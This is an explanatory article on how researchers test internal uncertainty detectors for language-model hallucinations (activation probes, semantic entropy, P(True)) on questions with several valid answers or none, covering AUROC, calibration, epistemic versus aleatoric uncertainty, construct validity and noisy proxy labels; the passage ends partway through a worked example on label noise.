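# Validating internal uncertainty detectors when no ground truth exists

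## Internal uncertainty detectors and how they are normally tested

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one. Some of the sentences it produces are fluent but false. Researchers call these hallucinations, and readers usually can't spot them from the wording. An internal uncertainty detector uses the numbers a model computes while producing an answer to score the model's uncertainty. Researchers hope this score can warn readers about hallucinations.

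Researchers normally test an uncertainty detector by giving the model questions with known answers and checking whether the detector's scores are higher when the model answers incorrectly. But people also ask language models who will win an election, how to handle a difficult boss and whether a war is just. Researchers have no answer key for these questions, so they can't run the normal test on them, and a good result on trivia doesn't by itself show that the detector works on them.

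### From activations to a score

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called its hidden state or activations. The two models in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) each have 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token in each layer. No single number has an obvious meaning. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these lists without changing the model.

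Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, use about the simplest recipe there is:

1. Collect questions with reference answers and let the model answer each one.
2. Mark the model's answer 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The rule that does the marking is the correctness function.
3. Record the hidden state at one layer for each question.
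4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the mark from the hidden state.
5. Apply it to questions that played no part in the fitting.

The probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts w and b so that p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones, and the uncertainty score is 1 − p. Geometrically, w is a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the probe measures how far the hidden state lies along it.

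A detector's performance depends on which layer it reads. Cohen and colleagues got their best results from the middle of the stack, around layer 17 of 32 in one model. The way researchers choose the layer also affects the reported score. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to model outputs, picked the layer on a separate development set and only then scored the test questions. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which studies language models that generate text by diffusion, reported the best result over all layers, with no further held-out data. The best of thirty noisy scores is likely to be too high, so the two papers' figures aren't strictly comparable.

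The regression uses whatever in the activations separates right answers from wrong ones in the training set, which may not be uncertainty. If the model is good at geography and bad at chemistry, for example, the probe can learn to detect the subject of the question instead. This is one suspected reason why probes often fail outside their training data. Azaria and Mitchell guarded against it by training on five topics and testing on a sixth. Their classifier, a small neural network rather than a linear probe, read activations as the model processed true statements such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and their false counterparts. It labelled 71% to 83% of them correctly on average, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%.

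### Detectors that start from the output

Several alternative uncertainty scores use the model's output instead of its activations. They aren't strictly internal detectors, but researchers compare probes with them and sometimes train probes to imitate them.

The output-probability margin requires the least computation. It is the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most probable answers. A model that assigns 0.48 to option B and 0.45 to option C has a margin of 0.03. Many experiments instead use the probability of the most probable answer alone.

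*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True). The model first answers a question. A second prompt then repeats the question with the proposed answer and asks whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). The paper also describes P(IK), short for "I know", an ancestor of today's correctness probes that scores the question before any answer exists. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then added an extra output to the model and trained it together with the whole model to predict the label, whereas training a probe leaves the model unchanged.

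Lorenz Kuhn, Sebastian Farquhar and others devised semantic entropy to measure how much a model's answers vary in meaning rather than wording, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes it, the method samples several answers to the same question, typically ten, and groups two answers together when a separate language model finds that each implies the other. It then computes the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. For example, when a model is asked three times for the capital of France, H is 0 if it answers Paris every time and ln 3, about 1.10, if it answers Naples, Rome and Berlin.

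Because of the repeated sampling, computing semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much compute as answering once, so Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict it. They computed semantic entropy for a set of questions, split the values into high and low, and fitted a logistic regression to predict that label from the hidden state of a single answer. The training needs no answer key. When they added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's score fell too, although it was not trained on questions with passages. This is decent evidence that the probe tracks the spread of the model's answers. The probe also did very well on a set of biomedical questions, even from early layers, but Kossen and colleagues attributed this to the many yes-no questions in the set. Those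 allow few distinct answers and so have low entropy, which means a probe can do well just by detecting the type of question.

Whether a semantic entropy probe finds errors is a separate matter, and to settle that one needs marked answers again.

### Ranking and calibration

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it works for semantic entropy, which isn't a probability, as well as for probes.

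Calibration is how closely a detector's confidence matches the share of answers that are right. About 80% of the answers given a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Kadavath and colleagues calculate calibration error by sorting predictions into ten groups by confidence, then averaging the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its predictions that are right. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It reflects both calibration and how well the detector ranks right answers above wrong ones. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always returns 0.5 gets 0.25.

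Take five answers, three of them right, and two invented detectors that return a confidence for each:

| Answer | Mark | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 2 | right | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 3 | right | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| **AUROC** | | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| **Calibration error** | | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.365 | 0.240 |

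A scores the right answer higher in all six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer. But its average confidence is 0.97 when only 60% of the answers are right. All its scores fall in one group, so its calibration error is 0.97 − 0.60 = 0.37. B is perfectly calibrated and has the better Brier score, but it gives every answer the same confidence. Someone with enough marked answers could repair A by rescaling its scores without changing their order, but this wouldn't help B because its scores would still all be the same.

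Real detectors can rank questions well and still be poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues trained a P(IK) classifier only on trivia and tested it on arithmetic, where it had an AUROC of 0.928 and a Brier score of 0.194. On trivia, its AUROC was worse, at 0.864, but its Brier score was better, at 0.151. Comparing the two tasks is a bit rough because Brier scores shift with the share of right answers. Comparing results on arithmetic alone is cleaner. After training on several tasks, including arithmetic, the AUROC rose only to 0.987, while the Brier score dropped to 0.042. The trivia-only classifier's main weakness on arithmetic was probably calibration.

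### Current results on factual questions

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to flag fabricated names, dates and citations token by token. On TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, their probe on the 70-billion-parameter model Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUROC of 0.948, against 0.810 for semantic entropy. Both methods scored lower on long answers, with 0.867 for the probe and 0.714 for semantic entropy. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct entities in these long answers, the probe caught about 65% of the fabricated ones.

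Other work on TriviaQA gives less consistent results. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, and Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, both tested a smaller Llama model that Obeso and colleagues also used. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tested an even smaller one. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA.

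| Work | Model | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Classifier on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srey and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | 0.817 | 0.837 |
| Dakhmouche and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.771 | 0.829 | 0.877 |
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.910 | 0.918 |
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | – | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| *Entropy Alone is Insufficient* | Llama-3.2-3B | – | 0.884 | 0.813 |

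In the last row the order reverses, and semantic entropy scores higher. The first three rows use the same model and question set, yet the AUROC varies by nine points for semantic entropy and twelve for P(True). The groups differed in their prompts and implementations, among other things, and it's hard to know which difference caused the variation. An AUROC measures the whole set-up, including the correctness function, so it's a mistake to quote it as a property of the detector alone.

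Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that problem in *OpenHalDet* by running 16 detectors on 17 datasets under one protocol. A language model compares every response with reference answers and labels it correct, hallucinated or an abstention. The protocol drops abstentions and scores each detector by AUROC on the remaining responses. With Llama-3.1-8B on question answering, the best detector averaged 0.82. The worst, which also reads activations, averaged 0.56. Methods that use activations reached the highest scores, but no type of method, whether based on activations, output probabilities or text alone, led everywhere.

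### Four ways to have no answer key

Every measure above requires answers marked right or wrong. Without those marks AUROC is undefined, because it compares right answers with wrong ones. Researchers have mostly kept to questions whose answers they can mark. Azaria and Mitchell required statements with a clear true or false label and threw out 48 scientific facts that at least one annotator questioned. As late as August 2026, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues) described existing uncertainty methods as built almost entirely for single-turn question answering. Marks can be missing for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

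Sometimes the outcome hasn't happened yet. A model can predict whether electric cars will make up more than half of new car sales worldwide in 2035, and a probe can score its answer, but nobody can label the answer right or wrong until 2036. By then the developer will probably have retired the model.

Advice poses the opposite problem, because a question can have too many good answers. If someone asks how to tell an old friend that she won't lend him money again, dozens of replies would serve her well. The recipe for training a probe requires a reference answer, and if a marker writes one, a different but equally good reply gets a 0. The detector is then penalized for scoring that reply as confident. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with a simple example of the problem, which is to ask a model for a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picks integers at random will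 be right about three times in four, and so will appear to "know" the answer. Semantic entropy misleads in the other direction. If a model names ten different composite numbers in ten tries, its entropy is the highest possible for ten samples, ln 10 or about 2.30, even though every answer is correct. That spread is entirely aleatoric (it comes from the range of acceptable answers) rather than epistemic (due to something the model hasn't learned).

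People disagree about the standard itself when they make value judgements, such as whether a doctor may help a terminally ill patient to die at the patient's request. Two thoughtful markers can agree on every fact and still give opposite marks because they hold different views of what makes an answer right. With some other questions, the person involved can at least report later whether the reply worked. If the second marker reverses every mark of the first, an AUROC of 0.9 becomes 0.1, even though the model and detector are the same. Throwing out the disputed items, as Azaria and Mitchell did, would then leave nothing to test on.

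Finally, an answer may exist that nobody can check, such as the number of fish alive in Lake Victoria at noon on 1 January 1900. Milder cases are common in ordinary text. Obeso and colleagues used a language model with web search to label entities as supported, not supported, or lacking sufficient information, and they counted the last group as hallucinated. This is sensible for a tool that warns readers about unsupported details, but it means that a true but obscure name counts as an error if the search can't confirm it. A detector that merely responds to obscurity is then scored as having detected a falsehood.

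## What a detector can be right about when there is no single answer

Before testing a detector on questions without an answer key, researchers have to decide what its score should measure. The choice hardly matters on trivia, because a model that keeps changing its answer usually lacks the relevant knowledge. On open questions, quantities that are correlated on trivia no longer rise and fall together, so a detector can measure one of them accurately and be useless for the others.

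### Four possible targets

A detector's target is the quantity its makers claim it measures. There are at least four candidates:

- the chance of error, or how likely a marker is to mark the answer wrong
- the distance from the right spread of answers, for questions where several answers deserve some probability
- the expected human split, or how evenly informed people would divide
- the stability of the model's own view, or how likely the model is to give the same answer when asked again

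An invented example has four yes-or-no questions, two about facts and two about values. We assume for now that informed people answer in exactly the proportions of the right spread, so they all answer "yes" to the factual questions and split evenly on the value questions.

| Question | Model answers "yes" | Chance of error | Distance from right spread | Human split | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
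| Fact, model guesses | 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Fact, model confidently wrong | 1% | 0.99 | 4.61 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Value, model goes both ways | 50% | undefined | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Value, model one-sided | 99% | undefined | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

Distance is a divergence defined below, the human split is the entropy of people's answers, and instability is the chance that two answers sampled from the model differ. A score has to put these questions in a single order, and no order fits all three measures. If the score follows instability, the model that guesses at a fact ties with the model that goes both ways on a value question. If it follows distance, the confidently wrong answer ranks highest and the even-handed value answer lowest. If it follows the human split, both value questions rank above both facts.

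Users also need different information depending on the question. Someone checking a drug dose needs to know how likely the answer is to be wrong. Someone asking about assisted dying may care more that informed people disagree, which they couldn't learn from a model that gives the same opinion every time.

### Validity without a criterion

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before language models existed, because nobody can look up a person's true level of anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) addressed cases in which researchers accept no single outside measurement as adequate. They called the unobservable attribute a construct and argued that support for a test has to come from a pattern of results. In their made-up example, scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam.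 X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. X also correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. Ambition ought to correlate with class and vocational aim, so anxiety is the better interpretation.

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this reasoning into a procedure in 1959. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare the correlations. Measures of the same trait should correlate across methods (convergent validity), while measures of different traits should correlate only weakly, even when they share a method (discriminant validity).

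A probe for epistemic uncertainty should therefore agree with other measures of what the model hasn't learned, and its output shouldn't change when only the subject, length or layout of the question does. The probes in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) failed the second requirement, known as discriminant validity. They distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of a language model, and a permutation test put the probability of this happening by chance below 1 in 5,000. But task format explained the whole effect, and the model's reasoning behaviour didn't vary with the supposed mode.

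*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) gives a text classifier two uncertainty scores, which behave as one would hope. The epistemic score, the variance across an ensemble, rises with the classifier's errors. The aleatoric score, which the system learns, has a correlation of 0.78 with disagreement among human annotators and doesn't follow the errors. However, the aleatoric score tracks disagreement only where disagreement labels exist, so it's not much help on questions without them.

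This kind of validation is slow and may never reach a conclusion. Cronbach and Meehl warned that when two tests that should agree don't, the correlation can't show whether one test, the other, or the construct is at fault. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

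The distance from the right spread has an exact definition, which Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, use to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Let p be the model's probabilities over answers with different meanings, and let p* be the right probabilities. If someone asks which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks, p* puts everything on insulin. If someone asks for a medication for type 2 diabetes, p* covers metformin and several other drugs. Total uncertainty is the cross-entropy, −Σ p*ₖ ln pₖ, and it splits into two parts:

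CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

The aleatoric part is H(p*), the entropy of the correct distribution p*, and it stays the same however much the model learns. The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p*‖p) = Σ p*ₖ ln(p*ₖ / pₖ), which is zero when the model's distribution p matches p* and grows as the two move apart.

Suppose the model gives two answers equal probability, so p = (0.5, 0.5). If p* is also (0.5, 0.5), the aleatoric part is ln 2, about 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), and the epistemic part is 0. If p* is (1, 0), the aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is 0.69. The total and the model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so someone who sees only those probabilities can't tell whether the model has the spread exactly right or is guessing between two answers when only one is correct.

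Tomov and colleagues prove that this holds for every output distribution and every score computed from it. For any p over K answers, the epistemic part is 0 if p* equals p. If p* instead puts all its probability on the answer that is least likely under p, the epistemic part is minus the natural logarithm of that answer's probability under p. That probability is at most 1/K, so the epistemic part is at least ln K. The score is the same in both cases because p is the same. Semantic entropy is a function of p, so the proof covers it.

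Semantic entropy works so well on trivia because each question has one right answer, which reduces the epistemic part to −ln p(right answer). A spread-out p can't put much probability on the right answer, so high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. Low entropy doesn't guarantee low epistemic uncertainty, but a well-trained model can't often be confidently wrong without having a large average loss. Both arguments depend on p* putting all its probability on one answer, as it does for trivia.

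Ensembles have the same weakness. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to query several models and measure how far each one's probabilities lie from their average. This measure reaches its maximum when each model puts all its probability on a different answer. But if all those answers are equally good, the average is exactly right and its epistemic uncertainty is zero.

### Detectors on questions with several answers

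To get values of p* for testing detectors under these conditions, Tomov and colleagues built two datasets, MAQA* with 468 questions and AmbigQA* with 2,553, from existing collections of questions with several answers. They rephrased each question to ask for exactly one answer, as in "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" Then they searched English Wikipedia for passages containing both a keyword from the question and a candidate answer, and used a language model to check that each passage stated the fact. An answer's share of the confirmed passages became its probability in p*. For a question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen*, they found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33.

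They tested three models, each in a base version and an instruct version (trained further to follow instructions), and estimated p from 30 sampled answers per question. The probes learn to predict the epistemic part from the activations at the end of the question, before the model begins to answer. The measure is concordance, the chance that the question with the higher score in a pair also has the higher epistemic uncertainty, and guessing gives 0.5. In the table, SE means semantic entropy and "probe" means the linear probe.

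| Model | TriviaQA: SE | TriviaQA: probe | MAQA*: SE | MAQA*: probe | AmbigQA*: SE | AmbigQA*: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B Instruct | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
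| Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Semantic entropy's score drops steeply on both new datasets. The ensemble measure's score drops too, from about 0.86 on TriviaQA to about 0.50 on MAQA*. Bigger models don't fix this and may make it worse. Across four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model often hasn't learned any of the answers, so its entropy still reflects ignorance. A larger model comes closer to the right spread of answers, and its entropy is then a poor guide to what it has failed to learn.

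The evidence on probes is less clear than Tomov and colleagues suggest when they conclude that hidden states contain no signal about epistemic uncertainty beyond what the output distribution holds. On MAQA*, the linear probe beats semantic entropy in all six models, by four to seven points. When the detector only had to separate questions above and below an epistemic uncertainty of ln 2, the linear probe on Gemma 3 12B reached an AUROC of 0.69 on MAQA*, against 0.56 for semantic entropy. Not every probe collapsed on MAQA*, either. On the base version of Qwen, the linear probe scores a mediocre 0.65 on both TriviaQA and MAQA*.

 

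The probes were trained on epistemic uncertainty itself, an advantage semantic entropy didn't have. All six models answered the same 468 MAQA* questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. On AmbigQA*, the linear probe scores below semantic entropy in four models, ties in one and scores a point higher in another. A probe could also beat chance without detecting the model's ignorance, by estimating the number of valid answers from a question's wording. This would help because a model that always gives the same answer is further from p* when a question has ten valid answers than when it has two. In the probes' favor, three-fold cross-validation left only about 312 MAQA* questions to train each one, which is few for activations with thousands of dimensions. The results suggest that these probes found a weak signal of uncertain origin, but they don't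 establish that activations add nothing.

### Is corpus frequency the right spread?

All these numbers depend on treating Wikipedia counts as p*. Tomov and colleagues checked the counts against two other text collections. The resulting distributions differed little, and swapping one collection for another barely changed the results. Allowing for noise in the counts made the detectors look slightly worse. These checks show that the counts are reproducible, but not that a model ought to match them. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that no work has shown that language models approach this distribution as their training data grow without limit.

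The *Frozen* question shows what is at stake. A model that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" 1% of the time is never wrong. Its divergence from (0.67, 0.33) is nevertheless about 0.9 nats, more than the 0.69 of a model that tosses a coin between a right and a wrong answer to a factual question. By this standard, having a favourite among correct answers counts as ignorance. This matters for the instruct models in particular, because their entropy collapsed to zero on most questions. A detector that gave the Elsa model a low score would be right about the chance of error and wrong about the distance from p*. (Frequency causes a different problem as well, since models tend to know often-repeated facts better.)

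For a value question, the corresponding p* would be the share of passages that assert each view. Wikipedia mostly reports who holds a moral view and seldom asserts one, so it would have few passages to count. Other collections would have more, but the shares would depend on who writes and how often. If 70% of the passages on assisted dying approve of it, a model that approves 70% of the time matches p* and so has zero epistemic uncertainty, even though it may lack facts or arguments that should change its view.

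Choosing p* also means taking a side in a philosophical dispute. Suppose a model is evenly split on assisted dying. Someone who thinks the question has one right answer would put all the probability in p* on that answer and count 0.69 nats of epistemic uncertainty. If they thought both answers were equally acceptable, they would set p* to (0.5, 0.5) and count none. No experiment on the model can settle which view is right. Replacing p* with a poll of experts gives researchers something to measure, but the target is then the expected human split.

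*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) avoids the problem differently, by asking the model for a probability distribution over the possible answers instead of one answer. There is then a single correct response, the true distribution. Sampling several such responses can separate cases that have the same p. If a model gives (0.5, 0.5) ten times, its responses don't vary at all. If it gives (1, 0) five times and (0, 1) five times, the average is still (0.5, 0.5), but each response is 0.69 nats from that average. This distinguishes a model that consistently rates both answers equally likely from one that alternates between certainty in each. It doesn't show that a consistent distribution is correct, because a model can give the same wrong distribution ten times.

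### Signs of separate sources in the activations

The non-identifiability proof applies to scores computed from p alone. Activations also carry information about the question, and wording such as "name one of" suggests that p* covers several answers. So the proof doesn't rule out a probe that tells the two kinds of uncertainty apart. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to look at activations. It bounds a model's epistemic uncertainty by the distance between its last hidden state and an ideal model's. Nobody has the ideal model's hidden state, so the distance has to be estimated by other means.

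In an early attempt, *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a larger model in place of the ideal one to classify uncertainty about single tokens. A model's uncertainty is epistemic after "Vänern is the largest lake in", where only one continuation is right, but can be aleatoric after "Vänern is", where many would do. They ran a small and a large model over the same text and picked tokens on which the small model was uncertain. They labelled that uncertainty epistemic if the large model was confident and aleatoric if it was uncertain too. Probes on the small model's activations then had to predict the label without access to the large model.

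The probes reached an AUROC above 0.9, and probes trained only on Wikipedia articles still scored above 0.8 on computer code. The two models' entropies correlate strongly, so a probe could have scored well using only the small model's entropy. To prevent this, Ahdritz and colleagues trained separate probes within narrow bands of that entropy, where the correlation is negligible. They also balanced the classes so that the preceding token couldn't predict the class. This is decent evidence that activations contain information about the source of uncertainty that output entropy doesn't.

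It's weaker evidence about ignorance itself. The main task left out intermediate cases, and the label was wrong when the large model didn't know something either. The tokens labelled epistemic also tended to be dates, names and technical terms, so a probe might partly be detecting that a name is coming next. Transfer to code is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) studies ambiguity in whole questions. On the original AmbigQA, where people labelled questions as ambiguous or not, classifiers on Llama-3.1-8B's activations predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, while six output-based uncertainty scores reached 0.54 or 0.55. On TriviaQA, where a language model supplied the ambiguity labels, the activations had no advantage over the output-based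 scores.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues then used predicted ambiguity to improve error prediction. They measured this with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 when a system withholds answers at random and 1 when it withholds every wrong answer first. For semantic entropy on AmbigQA with Qwen3-14B, predicted ambiguity raised the ratio from 0.421 to 0.513, while the true ambiguity labels raised it only to 0.471. They suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The predicted score may also pick up difficulty along with ambiguity, since the models did worse on ambiguous questions. That would help predict errors, but it would be a failure of discriminant validity.

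In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) divide uncertainty into ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. They take words that express doubt or certainty from published lists and sort them into these categories. For each word, they calculate the direction in a middle layer that pushes the model towards producing it. Subtracting the average certainty direction from the average doubt direction gives one direction per category, without any marked answers.

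To check that the categories aren't just imposed from a word list, Braun and colleagues wrote twelve pairs of nearly identical prompts for each category. In one pair, a morning van holds 40 crates and an evening van holds 64. One prompt says that "it" was loaded to three quarters of capacity, and the other says that the morning van was. They averaged the differences in activations between the paired prompts and looked up which words the average corresponded to most strongly. For ambiguity, "ambiguous" ranked second out of 248,320 vocabulary items, although the prompts avoid such words. For conflicting evidence, "controversial" ranked second.

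These directions overlap a good deal. The cosines between ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence are 0.51, 0.60 and 0.65, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 identical ones. The four axes of the finished U-Space are at right angles only because the construction makes them so. Braun and colleagues tested how well the overall score, which also includes the entropy of the model's output, predicts correctness. Averaged over three models and four benchmarks, it reached an AUROC of 0.711, while counting the tokens in the response reached 0.686. When they compared only responses of similar length, the token count fell to 0.524 and their score to about 0.69. So the score measures more than length, which is a useful discriminant result. But accuracy on these benchmarks can't show that the ambiguity axis responds to ambiguous questions and ignores questions that are merely hard.

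### Many valid answers and vague questions

The term "aleatoric" covers situations that affect uncertainty scores in opposite ways. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares them using 539 sets of three matched questions. One question in each set has a single answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," accepts any of several answers. The third leaves out so much context that the model should ask what the user means. The study ran 16 uncertainty methods, none of which reads activations, on five models.

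Having many valid answers inflated the uncertainty scores, as it does when someone asks a model for a composite number. Vague questions lowered them, because the models hardly ever asked for clarification and instead picked one interpretation. Their scores were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. Averaged over the models, the rejection ratio for semantic entropy fell from 0.589 on single-answer questions to 0.429 on questions with several valid answers, and to 0.444 when the test mixed clear and vague questions. With several valid answers, the ratio fell furthest for the method that asks the model to state its confidence, from 0.611 to 0.262. For two of the models, however, a few methods did slightly better with several valid answers. No single threshold can correct for both effects, since one requires lowering the score and the other raising it.

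A researcher can test whether a score tracks the number of good answers without knowing p*. In *Generation Space Size*, Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) wrote 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one clearly allows more answers than the other. For example, "Write an email" allows more than "Write an email to Dan". A score passes on a pair if it is higher for the broader prompt. Semantic entropy passed on 48% to 58% of pairs, depending on the model. A version of EigenScore, which measures how widely the activations for several sampled answers spread out, passed on 59% to 72%.

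This result is weaker evidence for using activations than it first appears. The original EigenScore, which uses only the last layer and last token, did no better than semantic entropy overall. Another version, computed by running the finished text through a separate model, did about as well as the best internal one. The improvement may therefore come from measuring spread on a continuous scale instead of sorting answers into groups. Cronbach and Meehl's warning applies here too, because a score's failure on a pair means either that the score is bad or that the model's range of possible answers really is too narrow.

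Changing the question offers a more direct test of where uncertainty comes from. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, gave ten sampled answers to a second language model and asked it whether the disagreement came from an unclear question, missing knowledge or both. For example, a model asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920 may answer Robert Borden or Arthur Meighen, because Meighen took over in July. Nan and colleagues then clarified the questions and sampled again. Disagreement fell sharply where the second model had identified an unclear question as the source, and changed little where it had identified missing knowledge.

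The same test would work for an internal detector without an answer key. A score for ambiguity should fall when the user clarifies the question, and a score for epistemic uncertainty should fall when the prompt supplies the missing fact. On a value question, the model may still give either answer after a researcher has clarified the question and supplied the facts. The remaining uncertainty could be a reasonable response to a question with more than one defensible answer, or a failure to think the arguments through, and neither clarification nor added facts will show which.

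## Proxy labels and the errors they carry into the score

Few researchers can pay people to mark thousands of answers, so most use software as the correctness function. Its marks are proxy labels, which stand in for ground truth when computing the detector's AUROC. *Position* (2026) points out that uncertainty has no ground truth of its own, so errors in the proxy labels directly affect the ranking of detectors.

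*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. Six used human marks. The most common substitute, used in 26 papers, was an LLM judge, a language model prompted to mark another model's answers. Only 14 of the 61 papers with automatic marks checked them against human ones.

### How software marks an answer

The simplest methods count shared words. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, allowing gaps. Dividing the length of this sequence by the length of the answer gives the precision P, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives the recall R. The score is usually F1 = 2PR/(P + R), and answers that score above a threshold, often 0.3, count as correct.

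Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". Then precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.29, so the answer counts as wrong. If the reference is instead "The capital of France is Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Rome", F1 is 0.83 and the answer counts as right.

Similarity models compare numerical representations of the two texts instead of their words, and most also need a threshold. An LLM judge usually gets the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and replies yes or no to whether the two answers mean the same thing.

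Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that the standard code for two other overlap measures returns zero if either text is too short, which means fewer than two words for ROUGE-2 and fewer than four for BLEU. Most reference answers in the usual question sets have one or two words, so these measures can mark a perfect answer wrong.

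*The Alignment Tax* (2026) labeled answers to the same 790 questions in two ways. Word overlap labeled 25.9% of them correct and 36.5% ambiguous, while an LLM judge labeled 54.6% correct. The AUROC of the uncertainty score under test changed little, from 0.571 to 0.599, so getting a similar AUROC from two sets of labels doesn't show that the labels agree.

### Random errors

Suppose a correctness function flips each mark with probability p, regardless of the answer and of the detector's score. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers,

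noisy AUROC = AUROC(1 − 2p) + p

A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 therefore measures 0.74 when 10% of the marks are wrong. To see why, take one answer marked right and one marked wrong:

- In 81% of such pairs both marks are correct, and the detector ranks the pair properly 80% of the time.
- In 1% both marks are wrong. The pair is the wrong way round, so the detector gets credit only 20% of the time.
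- In the other 18% the two answers are really both right or both wrong, and the detector gets credit half the time.

The total is 0.81 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.74.

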